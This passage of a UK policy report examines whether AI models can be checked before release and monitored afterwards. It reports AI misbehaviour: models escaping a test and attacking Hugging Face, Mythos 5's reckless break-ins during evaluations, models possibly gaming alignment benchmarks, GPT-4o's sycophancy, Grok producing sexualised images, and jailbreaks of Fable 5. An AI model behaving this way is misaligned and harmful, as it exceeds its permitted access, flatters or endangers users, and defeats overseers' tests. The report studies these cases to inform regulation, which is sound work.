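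OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for models called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but software companies use versions with dates in their names. The report does not say which dated version produced the results, so a company cannot tell from it whether they apply to the version it uses. DeepSeek kept one product name in use for 19 months while the model behind it changed over ten documented releases. If the London company had built its note-taking software on that name, it could have learned little from a safety test in the first month about the model it was using in the last.

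The companies that host a model can introduce further differences. Microsoft's cloud service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own service does not. Hosts can also store a model's parameters at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run but can affect its answers. Only one of the seven hosts disclosed the precision it used.

Abraham and Bucknall measured what companies disclose, not how often they change their models or whether the changes make the models more dangerous, so a low score is not evidence that a developer swapped a safe model for an unsafe one. The scores also come from a single rater. The finding that no company offers an outside check is still hard to dispute, because one counterexample would have disproved it and the researchers looked for one and found none.

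This problem is much easier to solve than that of models recognising tests. One host, Replicate, already labels each model with the kind of code that an auditor could use to compare files, and a British gate could require something similar for hosted models. Abraham and Bucknall also suggest three triggers for action after an update. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, a measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documents, and a change to a part such as a filter or the built-in instructions would require a notice. Their thresholds are only illustrative, but triggers like these could supply the limits that a change control plan needs.

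### Training for the test

Once a test decides whether a company can sell its model, the company has a reason to improve the score by any means available. The obvious defence is to keep the questions secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests this defence in a computer simulation of the AI market.

The simulation has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media outlet, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. In some runs, language models make the organisations' decisions, and in others fixed rules do. Developers spend money each month on research, safety or their products, and learn from their scores which abilities a benchmark rewards. Customers' satisfaction depends on what a model can do for them. The researchers compare each benchmark's score with the satisfaction of the customers whose needs the benchmark most resembles.

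Replacing public benchmarks with private ones narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction in most cases but widened it in a few. A private benchmark weights abilities in its own undisclosed way. If it gives more weight than the public one did to abilities that customers care little about, its score is a worse guide to satisfaction, even though nobody has seen the questions.

The experiment simulated secret benchmarks, not audits before release, so it gives no direct estimate of whether requiring approval before release would work. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, and they built the mismatch between benchmarks and customers' needs into it. The useful hypothesis for a regulator is that keeping a test secret can stop developers from tailoring models to it but can't fix a badly chosen test. An approval body would have to keep checking its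 tests against real-world harm.

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, thinks the problem is more fundamental for loss of control. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. She worries that people are talking about auditing and verification before the science can support them.

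### What a gate could still catch

The best reply from supporters of a gate is that tests can rule out some dangerous abilities, even if they can't predict everything, and that this is enough for the short list of severe harms where a gate makes most sense. If skilled testers remove a model's refusals and give it good tools and plenty of computing power, but it still can't complete the basic steps of an attack, a criminal is unlikely to get much from it soon, because rewording a request can't bring out an ability the model doesn't have.

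Comparing models also helps. In July, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber skills. If a new model is weaker than those already in wide use, a regulator has some reason to think it adds little danger, provided the older models have similar safeguards and are no easier to control.

But a test result can become outdated if someone later trains the model further, connects it to better tools or spends more on running it. A gate could deal with this by limiting how long approval of a hosted model lasts and requiring repeat tests. For an open-weight model, the testers would have to try such changes themselves before release. AISI found in October that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that the protection might not survive further training.

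Tests can also pick out a model that behaves unusually badly. Mythos 5 behaved far worse than the other models in AISI's simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which covers four separate break-ins during the company's cyber evaluations, used different tests and also found that Mythos 5 seemed to be an outlier, in this case for biased reasoning and recklessness. If a regulator had seen such results in June, it would have had good grounds to delay the launch or restrict the model. This evidence is weaker because both organisations reported their results after the incidents, when they knew what to look for.

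Much of the present weakness in testing comes from voluntary arrangements for access, which Parliament could change. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A regulator could insist on seeing that evidence. Six of the nine developers in *Silent Updates* have terms of service that directly restrict benchmarking or could be read as doing so, and a law could protect researchers who test models in good faith. A legal minimum testing period would also allow slower work, such as trials with novices.

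AISI's researchers suspect that Anthropic's training methods rewarded Mythos 5 for finishing tasks even when it reasoned badly about what was allowed, but they couldn't confirm this without more information about the training. Even full access might not have been enough, because Anthropic investigated its own training after the earlier incidents and could not find a single root cause. A legal right to information would stop developers from withholding it, but investigations would still be limited by how little anyone understands these models.

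### Checking the forecasts

People have argued about the value of these tests for years with little evidence comparing what testers expected of a model with what it later did. That is the most relevant evidence, and a regulator could start collecting it now.

Before each launch, AISI would write down forecasts about the version to be released. For example, it might give a 10% chance that the model will make at least five unauthorised attempts to enter an outside computer system in its first six months. AISI would give the forecasts to someone independent, who would compare them with the incident records at the end of the forecast period. With 15 models a year, 20 forecasts for each would give 300 results in the first year. If the tests were informative, about one in ten of the forecasts at 10% would come true, and about half of those at 50%. AISI's forecasts would also have to be more accurate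 than those of someone who knew only how the developer's previous model had behaved.

Comparing forecasts made from tests with incidents after release could mislead. If AISI finds a flaw and the developer repairs it, the forecast incident never happens and a useful test looks like a false alarm. The testers should therefore make their forecasts after the repairs. The regulator would also have to compare rates of incidents, not totals.

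Incidents are also counted only if somebody finds them. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its own cyber tests and reported three break-ins. It had missed a group of records that contained a fourth. It then widened its search to 481 million records and found no others as serious. A regulator that relied on the first count would have missed one of the four break-ins, even though the developer was trying to be thorough.

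A faster check would use models that have been in use for a year. AISI could give ten of them to testers who haven't seen their incident records. The testers would run today's evaluations and rank the models from safest to most dangerous. If the ranking matched the models' incident rates, Parliament would have a much better reason to let a test result stop a launch. If the two seemed unrelated, the money would do more good in staged releases and monitoring. The testers would need the original versions, which is another reason to make developers keep them.

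None of this would work directly for the worst harms, because there is no record of AI-assisted pandemics to compare with the forecasts. A regulator would have to assume that tests which predict break-ins and fraud are also some guide to the risk from biological weapons. That assumption is weakest where a catastrophe would require abilities that no earlier model has had.

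## Can harm be found and undone after release?

Tests before release miss some failures, so regulators have to catch them afterwards. Monitoring protects people only if somebody notices and reports the harm, and somebody can then stop or reverse it. A pharmacist might notice a wrong dose and correct it without ever telling the company that made the software. If she does report it, the company can fix the software, but that doesn't help a patient who has already taken the drug.

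### Fourteen days, 1,400 people

Suppose people use a model 100 million times a day and it causes one serious harm per million uses. It would then harm 100 people a day. If people report 5% of cases and a fix takes 14 days, the model would harm 1,400 people before the fix, and the regulator would get 70 reports.

Better reporting helps only if it leads to faster action. If people reported 20% of cases and the fix still took 14 days, the regulator would get 280 reports and the fault would still harm 1,400 people. More reports are useful because they let the regulator recognise the fault sooner. Suppose the regulator needs 50 reports to tell a real fault from the usual complaints, and the developer then takes four days to repair it. At five reports a day, the 50 reports take ten days to arrive, so the fix takes 14 days in all.

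| Share of cases reported | Time to reach 50 reports | Time to repair | People harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 days | 4 days | 1,400 |
| 20% | 2.5 days | 4 days | 650 |
| 5% | 10 days | 6 hours | 1,025 |
| 20% | 2.5 days | 6 hours | 275 |
| 1% | 50 days | 4 days | 5,400 |

The number of people harmed is N/r + ht, where N is the number of reports the regulator needs to recognise the fault, r is the share of cases that people report, h is the number of people harmed each day and t is the repair time in days. In the first row, the fault harms 50/0.05 = 1,000 people before the regulator recognises it, and 100 × 4 = 400 more during the repair.

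The 1,000 doesn't depend on how common the fault is. A fault a tenth as common would take 100 days to produce 50 reports, but it would harm the same 1,000 people in that time. If people used the model ten times as much, the 50 reports would arrive within a day, and the fault would then harm 4,000 people during the repair. Fast repair therefore matters most for the models that everyone uses, and good reporting matters most for smaller products. (A popular model would also attract more unfounded complaints, so the regulator would probably need more than 50 reports.)

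The calculation assumes that people can see the harm immediately. If a wrong diagnosis took a month to discover, the fault would harm another 3,000 people in that time.

### How much goes unreported

The 5% in the example is close to the reporting rate for medicines. In 2006 the drug safety researchers Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects people had reported with those that researchers found by looking for them. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises the results. Across the studies' 43 estimates, the median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. Even for specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was 85%.

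Even severe harm can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which the skin comes away and patients often die. Canada had 674 cases in six years, and its national monitoring programme received reports of 4% of them. But one Australian centre reported 71.6% of its 81 cases of severe skin reactions, so low reporting isn't inevitable. At the Canadian rate, the fault in the example above would harm 1,250 people before the regulator had 50 reports, compared with about 70 people at the Australian rate.

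Reports can also mislead. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes documented cases in which drug companies disguised the nature of the reactions they reported.

People may report harm from AI even less often than harm from drugs. A doctor who suspects a side effect usually knows which drug the patient took, but a surgery may blame a tired GP for a wrong dose that came from its software. It may also not report the error because it worries about being sued. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, which gives the organisation most likely to see the harm a reason not to report it.

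### Incident databases and misuse reports

Most public records of AI harm start with news reports. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, collects accounts of harm and near harm. People submit these accounts, mostly as links to news articles, and the database's editors group the articles about each event. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to search the world's news for similar events.

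These databases help developers learn what kinds of harm occur, including deepfakes, fraud, wrongful arrests and crashes involving self-driving cars, and check their plans against them. They are a poor guide to how often harm occurs, because a journalist is more likely to write about a chatbot that swears at a customer than about a wrong dose that a pharmacist corrected. News articles also seldom give the version of the model, and nobody knows how many people used it without trouble. If the number of entries doubles in a year, the cause may be more harm, more use or more press interest.

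Developers can see misuse that never reaches the press, because they hold records of what people asked their models to do. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on accounts they have banned. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic described a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, then spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts and warning victims. The organisations under attack could not easily have known that Claude was involved, so the case is good evidence for monitoring by developers. But Anthropic detected the campaign too late to protect the organisations that the group had already entered.

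A developer chooses which cases of misuse to publish and can report only those it catches, so ten published cases may be nearly all of the misuse or a tiny fraction of it. The developer also cannot see what an attacker does after moving to another company's model.

Detection also depends on how long the developer keeps its records. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) acknowledges that this had "real costs for us with customers". Thirty days may be enough to investigate a hacking campaign, but a misdiagnosis can be discovered long after the records have been deleted.

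British officials have no right to receive any of this evidence routinely. After OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, Chi Onwurah asked the AI minister, in a letter published by the House of Commons, what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether they were adequate.

### Three timelines

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), Ofcom (2026) and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

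| Stage | GPT-4o update | Sexualised images from Grok | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 24 April 2025: OpenAI begins the rollout | Late 2025: reports of misuse emerge | 9 June 2026: Anthropic releases the model |
| Recognition | 27 April: OpenAI concludes that the model is misbehaving | 5 January 2026: Ofcom contacts X | By 12 June: US officials learn of a way round the safeguards |
| First action | 27 April, late evening: OpenAI changes the model's instructions | 12 January: Ofcom opens an investigation | 12 June: US order; Anthropic suspends access for everyone |
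| Main remedy | 28–29 April: OpenAI restores the previous version | 15 January: X says it has stopped Grok's account from making such images | 30 June: US lifts the order; access returns on 1 July |

Of these cases, the GPT-4o update provides the strongest support for monitoring. OpenAI had trained the new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The result was so sycophantic that it endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and launched it anyway. The company then took about three days to recognise the problem and two more to finish restoring the old version.

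A formal reporting scheme might have been slower, because people seldom complain about a chatbot that agrees with them. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even five days exposed many of them. Restoring the old version did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. Experts told Fortune (2025) that flattery had no easy fix, and that dealing with it fully would require bigger changes to how developers build and train models.

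Harm was easy to notice in the Grok case because people posted the images publicly on X. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, describes users "undressing" photographs of real women and children. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics studied posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* reports that X later limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers, and announced that it would block people from making such images in countries where they are illegal. The remedy seems to have been incomplete, because The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images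 on request, even when users said that the people in them had not consented.

Ofcom acted within days, but its legal process takes much longer. It planned to test Grok on X from its own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert. By 14 October, nine months after opening the case, it was still gathering evidence and had not issued provisional findings. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still listed the case as open in early December. The process is slow partly because X has a right to a fair hearing, which matters when a fine can reach 10% of worldwide revenue.

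A regulator can also know about a harm but have no legal power over its source. Ofcom (2026) explained in its February update that it couldn't investigate illegal images made by the standalone Grok service. The Online Safety Act generally covers chatbot-generated images only if they are pornographic or users can share them with one another on the service.

Ofcom used its powers to demand information and found that, in some circumstances, accounts that had not passed an age check could see pornography on X. This fault was unrelated to the reports about Grok, and X corrected it immediately. But neither Ofcom nor X can retrieve a sexualised picture from everyone who saved it.

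The American government acted fastest, and on thin evidence. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the Commerce Department then ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. British customers lost access to the model even though no British authority had made a decision.

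Anthropic later found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders could check it by running the same prompts. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, objects that the order followed a single report about one way round the safeguards, not a systematic evaluation of whether Fable 5 was riskier than other models. The reasons for lifting the order were also obscure. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, while Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) says it was unclear which changes had satisfied officials. Anthropic added a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts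 harmless coding more often.

A regulator that acted on one report, instead of waiting for 50, would stop the fault in the earlier example after it had harmed an average of about 20 people. It would also withdraw many safe models. Customers lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, although Anthropic knew of no harmful result from the technique.

Agreed measures of severity would give regulators options in between ignoring a report and withdrawing a model. Anthropic has proposed scoring each method of bypassing a model's safeguards on four points: how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort an attack takes, and how easily people can find the method. Amazon's technique would score low on the first point if Anthropic's tests are right. But the developer shouldn't be the only one assigning scores, because it could lose a product if the score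 is high.

### Easier to fix than a drug

Supporters of monitoring can fairly say that no drug company could match these remedies. A company that withdraws a drug has to reach pharmacies, hospitals and patients who have it at home. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters to itself, so it can change the model centrally and protect all its users within hours. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions the day it recognised the problem. Anthropic received the American order at 5.21 pm Eastern time and announced that day that it was removing access.

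The developer can also search its records for other people whom the fault affected and warn them, whereas drug companies rarely know who took their drugs. If software can spot the harm in those records, detection no longer depends on the few people who report it. This works well when a model gives instructions for a crime, but less well when it gives a wrong dose, because the record of the consultation may look normal and the harm happens later, at the patient's home.

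For ordinary faults in closed models, this is a convincing reason to accept some risk at launch. In the example, repairing the fault in six hours instead of four days cuts the number of people harmed during the repair from 400 to 25. It doesn't reduce the 1,000 harmed before anyone recognises the fault, so fast repair isn't a substitute for good reporting.

A fast repair can also cause problems. OpenAI spread its full rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid creating new faults. If a developer suddenly withdrew the model behind the Leeds surgery's software during morning appointments, GPs would have to go back to typing notes. The London company should therefore have a tested replacement ready, either an older version of the model or another developer's.

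Someone must also be willing to use the controls. OpenAI decided to restore the old GPT-4o, while the American government forced Anthropic to act. British officials have no general power to force a company to do so.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The argument from central control fails for open-weight models. Anyone who has downloaded the parameter file can run the model without any connection to the developer. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone use it. Meta had this problem in 2023 with LLaMA, a language model meant only for approved researchers. About a week after Meta announced it, someone posted a link to the parameters on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but they had already spread widely.

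A host such as Hugging Face can still take down the file, stop running the model for customers and warn account holders who downloaded it. Cloud companies can refuse to run it, which matters most for the largest models because few people own the hardware they need. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, while a top home graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory. Most people would have to rent computers from someone who could refuse. This limit doesn't apply to smaller models or compressed copies of larger ones.

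When one site removes a file, users often upload it to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models designed to imitate real people. Two months later the technology news site 404 Media reported that users had put more than 5,000 of these models on Hugging Face.

These measures work better against accidents than against misuse. A company whose open-weight model gives wrong doses will want the corrected version, but a criminal will keep the old one. Suppose cooperating hosts handle 60% of a model's use and correct the fault in four days, while the other 40% runs on private copies that nobody updates. The fault in the earlier example would still harm 40 people a day, or 14,600 over the following year.

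The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the low cost of Chinese open-weight models to speed up their adoption around the world, so models made abroad could become widely embedded in the British economy. British hosts could remove a faulty model, and regulators could warn the companies using it, but only if they knew which companies those were.

Publishing a model's parameters can't be reversed, so a developer could first offer the model only on its own servers for six months, monitor it for serious incidents, and publish the parameters if it found none. This would reveal many accidental faults, but less about what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

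### Harms that leave no time for correction

Waiting for 50 reports makes sense only when each case harms one person or a few. If a single use of a model helped someone release a pathogen, the first report might come from a hospital already filling with patients. Switching off the model would prevent another attack but would not stop the outbreak.

Some cyber-attacks are also too fast for notification to stop them. An AI agent could steal a hospital's records in minutes, while the cyber security bill sets a 24-hour deadline for a first notification. That notification can still help the next victim, but nobody can make stolen medical records private again, whereas a bank can often refund stolen money and an employer can reconsider a rejected CV.

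For harms like these, monitoring has to catch the failed attempts. Suppose 20 people try and fail to use a model for a mass poisoning before one succeeds. If each failure has a 5% chance of reaching the regulator, the chance that it hears of none is 0.95^20, or about 36%. If each has a 20% chance, that falls to about 1%. Near-miss reports are therefore far more useful here than reports of completed harm, though a regulator would still have to understand the warning and act on it in time. The first serious attempt might also succeed, in which case any report would come too late, so monitoring can't replace a gate for these harms.

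### Counting the missing reports

A regulator could test monitoring by estimating how much harm it misses. Suppose GP surgeries report 60 serious dosing errors in a month, and pharmacists who independently check the same notes find 50. If six errors are on both lists, the surgeries reported six of the pharmacists' 50, or 12%. If they reported the same share of all errors, the true total was about 500. This estimate is probably too low, because both groups are likely to notice the most obvious errors.

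To check how well staff detect deliberate misuse, outside testers could plant suspicious conversations, as in the earlier safety case, without warning them. These conversations should include new methods of misuse as well as familiar ones. The regulator could also ask hosts how much of an open-weight model's use they handle, but it would have to estimate the use of private copies from surveys of companies and investigations of attacks.

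Repair times are easier to measure. The regulator could announce a mock fault and time how long the developer took to identify the affected version, correct or withdraw it, and warn the companies that built on it. Some tests should take place at weekends, because OpenAI recognised its problem on a Sunday and Anthropic's order arrived late on a Friday afternoon. If hosted models regularly passed these tests and surgeries reported most serious errors, the case for a gate covering ordinary harms would be weak. If reporting stayed near 5%, or repairs took weeks, regulators would need stronger checks before release or release in much smaller stages.

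## Should checks fall on the model or on the products built from it?

Regulators have to decide what to check as well as when to check it. A foundation model needs different tests from the note-taking software built on it, and a different company controls each. The Ada Lovelace Institute studied American medical regulation and proposed approval for both, starting with the model. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, studied the same system but thought approval suited the product much better.

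### Where approval fits

A regulator can decide in advance what medical note-taking software ought to do. It can test the software on 1,000 recorded consultations, count the missing allergies and wrong doses in the notes, and measure how much typing the software saves. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that approval therefore works best for a finished application. A regulator approving the foundation model in the same way would have to identify every possible harm beforehand, which may be impossible.

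AI Now also wants regulators to examine benefits, which proposals for testing models tend to neglect. The FDA accepts side effects from a cancer drug that it would never accept from a hay fever tablet. A regulator could make a similar judgement about software that drafts doctors' notes, if it makes a mistake in one note in 200 but saves each doctor an hour a day. It can't do so for a model that drafts notes, finds software flaws and helps with homework, because there is no single benefit to weigh against the risk. It can only set limits for such a model, such as how much help it may give with a weapon.

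In *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?*, the AI Now Institute would still place some duties on model developers. They would at least have to document their models and training data, because nobody can evaluate a product properly without that information. For dangers that spread from one model to many users, the institute suggests learning from financial regulation. After the 2008 crisis, bank regulators paid more attention to which banks the others depended on and what would happen if one failed. An AI regulator could ask how many hospitals use the same model and what they would do if it stopped working. These ideas came partly from a discussion among more than 20 experts, who did not always agree.

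Ritchie argues for checking the model in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*. Ritchie, who co-wrote the earlier proposal for three statutory duties, says only the developer can fix some dangers, such as a model that starts sexual conversations with children or helps someone attack a bank. A company that builds a product on the model can add filters, but it can't retrain the model to resist manipulation. A regulator can ask the developer to fix the model once, or ask thousands of product makers that have neither the expertise nor the means to do so. Ritchie compares this with road safety, where the law covers both how people drive and whether cars have seat belts.

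The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Ritchie wants to add rules for models to the present system, which he thinks works well for some problems, and AI Now wants developers to provide documentation. They differ mainly over whether tests of a model alone could justify keeping it off the market. AI Now's objection is much weaker against tests for a few abilities that could cause severe harm than against a certificate that a model is safe in general.

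### Three regulators

The government's policy is to regulate most AI at the point of use. The table shows what that means for three kinds of product.

| Regulator and product | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| MHRA: software that helps to diagnose patients | The maker must register it and, for riskier devices, get a certificate from an approved body | The MHRA can demand monitoring records, investigate incidents and suspend supply |
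| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA): a bank's tool for assessing loans | The bank needs authorisation to lend, but the tool needs no separate approval | The FCA can demand information, appoint an investigator at the bank's expense, restrict its business and fine it |
| Ofcom: an image generator on a social network | The network must assess the risk of illegal content before adding it, but needs no approval | Ofcom can demand information, require changes, fine the network and ask a court to block it |

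None of these regulators approves foundation models, and each has only limited ways to reach a developer.

The MHRA's rules apply to the manufacturer, the company that puts a device on the market for a medical purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model is not automatically the manufacturer of medical products built on it. It could become a manufacturer if it marketed the model for diagnosis, so whom the rules apply to depends largely on a product's "intended purpose".

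That purpose can be hard to determine. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a workshop about an AI assistant from Numan, a company that offers weight-loss treatment. Participants were comfortable with the assistant giving general advice on diet. They thought it seemed more like a medical device once it explained a patient's own test results and remembered them over time, although each feature seemed low-risk on its own. They also gave disclaimers less weight when considering a specific product than when discussing the rules in general. A general chatbot can also explain test results, while its developer says it isn't meant for medical use.

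The FCA has chosen to rely on existing duties rather than write separate rules for AI. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. A bank remains responsible when it uses another company's model. If the bank outsources an important function, its contract must give the FCA access to relevant information and premises. This could extend the FCA's oversight to the model's developer, though a small lender may struggle to negotiate such terms with a frontier AI company.

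Since January 2025 the financial regulators have also been able to oversee some suppliers directly. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the regulators can then set rules for that supplier and investigate it. In January 2026, the Commons Treasury Committee complained that the Treasury had not designated anyone, and called for it to designate the most important AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year. The regime resembles AI Now's idea of treating a widely used model as a systemic risk. But its rules are mainly meant to keep services running, so a supplier could comply with them even if its model produced unfair decisions about borrowers.

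Ofcom's duties apply to whoever provides an online service. A social network that buys an image generator must manage the risk of illegal pictures on its service, while the model's supplier generally has no such duty. A developer can also be a provider if its chatbot searches the web or lets users share content with one another. These rules only partly covered the standalone Grok service. In February 2026 ministers promised to apply the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, which would cover developers that run chatbots but not those that only supply models to others.

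### Trying products out under supervision

Sandboxes let companies and regulators learn about a product before it goes on general sale. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. In a regulatory sandbox, the government temporarily relaxes certain rules so that a company can test its product in the live market. In an advisory sandbox, regulators only help companies understand the existing rules.

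The FCA opened a sandbox for financial technology in 2016, according to ITPro's *The tech industry reacts to the UK's AI Growth Lab*. In autumn 2025 it started AI Live Testing, in which firms including NatWest and Monzo try out AI in real markets with the FCA's support.

The MHRA uses its sandbox, the AI Airlock, to examine how well the medical device rules work for AI. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and covered seven products, chosen from 51 applications. One was TORTUS, a tool that listens to consultations and drafts notes, much like the software in the Leeds surgery.

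The company TORTUS had two safety filters. The "Shell", which removes invented content, worked both in a virtual environment and in real use. The "Context Guardrail" is meant to stop people from manipulating the model with hostile instructions. It helped keep the model to its task in virtual tests but made no significant difference in real use, because doctors weren't trying to manipulate it.

Without active safeguards, about 39% of real notes showed possible signs of content outside the tool's intended purpose. With safeguards, the figure fell to 20%, presumably mainly because of the Shell. Note-taking software can therefore end up giving advice on care even if nobody designed it to. A regulator that checked only the company's description of the product would miss this.

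The tool scored 0.989 for precision in real use. If that means about one statement in 90 was wrong, and the errors were independent, a 30-statement note would have a 28% chance of containing at least one error. Doctors make mistakes in their notes too, and some told the MHRA that they couldn't guarantee 99% accuracy. But participants expected doctors to check a reliable tool less carefully as they came to trust it, so the remaining errors would be more likely to reach the patient's record.

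The companies in the Airlock explored their own products, and the MHRA calls their case studies illustrative. The case studies are good evidence of the kinds of problem that real use reveals, but they don't reliably show how common those problems are across the market.

The government's AI Growth Labs are at an earlier stage. The first, for legal services, began as an advisory sandbox in June 2026. Participants must still meet every legal requirement, and taking part does not count as approval (UK government, *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*) or provide a "safe harbour" from enforcement (UK government, *AI Growth Lab*). Applications closed on 27 September (Bristol Law Society, *The Advisory AI Growth Lab*, 2026), and the Law Gazette expects participation to last up to nine months, so the full results are unlikely before 2027.

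Relaxing the rules for a trial would need the powers planned for the Regulating for Growth Bill. If a trial went well, the government could seek to make the change permanent. The original proposal ruled out relaxing certain protections, including those for consumers, workers, and health and safety, according to RPC's *UK proposes AI Growth Lab*. When a peer asked in March whether safety obligations would be off limits, the minister promised "robust safeguards" (Hansard, 2026), which was less definite than a list of rules that nobody may change. In September, HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) said the powers would be ready to use in 2027.

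A sandbox can work like the first stage of a staged release, with a regulator who watches the trial and can stop it. It suits products whose common faults appear quickly. But the bill's purpose is to remove rules that hold products back, so the people running a trial may be too ready to conclude that a rule was unnecessary. They could agree before the trial what would count as failure, and have someone outside the sponsoring department judge the result. Even a well-run trial of legal software would reveal little about whether the underlying model could help someone attack a power station.

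### A hospital buys the software

Suppose a hospital in Leeds buys the London company's note-taking software for its outpatient clinics. The developer has tested the underlying model for whatever dangers it chose, perhaps with AISI's help, but probably not for how well it writes outpatient notes.

The London company must work out whether its software is a medical device. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, software that only transcribes is probably not a device, but software that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation likely is. If the software is in Class I, the category for the lowest-risk devices, the company declares that the software meets the rules and registers it with the MHRA, which does not verify the stated purpose. NHS standards also require the company to prepare a clinical safety case, and the hospital to prepare its own for how it will use the software. The hospital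 must also consider the risks to patients' data.

The company and the hospital both check the software, but no independent body has to examine it before doctors use it. If the company designed it to diagnose patients directly, it would fall into a higher class and an approved body would have to assess it.

If the developer gives notice before moving its customers to a new version of the model, the London company can first compare the two versions on its stored consultations. For a Class I device, the company decides for itself whether the new version is good enough. It should update its safety case and tell the hospital, which should then review its own safety case. A company with a higher-class device would also have to consider whether the change was significant enough to need the approved body's agreement. If the developer changes the model without saying so, as some do, all of these steps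 may be missed.

NHS England used the MHRA's AI Airlock to explore a better process for Safe Summarisation, a tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital. Templeman-Coleman (2026), in *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*, asks whether a change control plan could cover replacing Claude 3.7 with Claude 4.6. The team's plan covered changes to the foundation model, its instructions, its reference data and the monitoring. A change could go ahead only if the tool passed set checks, including checks for invented content and completeness. The team would use the same measures to monitor the tool afterwards, so a problem in use could also trigger a change.

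Under the plan, moving to a newer model in the same family might count as a minor change, while moving to one that reasons differently might count as major. The team used synthetic data, so the exercise supports the procedure but doesn't show that it would catch a dangerous update in a working hospital.

Draft regulations published in 2026 would give such plans legal force, but only for devices that an approved body oversees, so the hospital's Class I software would be left out. The London company wouldn't need permission for an update anyway, but no approved plan would require particular tests.

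Now suppose the new version sometimes drops the word "no", so that "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain". A doctor who notices the error and corrects the note can report it through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but reporting is voluntary for staff. The company must report serious incidents it knows about, and marked increases in less serious ones, but it may never hear of this one. The developer may learn of the same fault from customers in other countries, but no medical device rule requires it to tell the company or the MHRA. If the software produced only transcripts and wasn't a device, those rules wouldn't require the company to report even a serious error.

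Other failures may never look like incidents. Nobody has to report that doctors have stopped reading the drafts properly, or that the software has begun to suggest diagnoses that happen to be right.

An official commission is advising the MHRA on new rules for AI in healthcare, with recommendations due in 2026. In 73% of the 761 responses to its call for evidence, respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People with concerns are more likely to answer such a call, so the figure doesn't measure opinion across the health service.

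### Monitoring what the tools have in common

A hospital may soon use a language model for dozens of tasks, and monitoring each task separately could hide a fault they all share. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring shared capabilities instead, such as summarising, translating and refusing unsafe requests.

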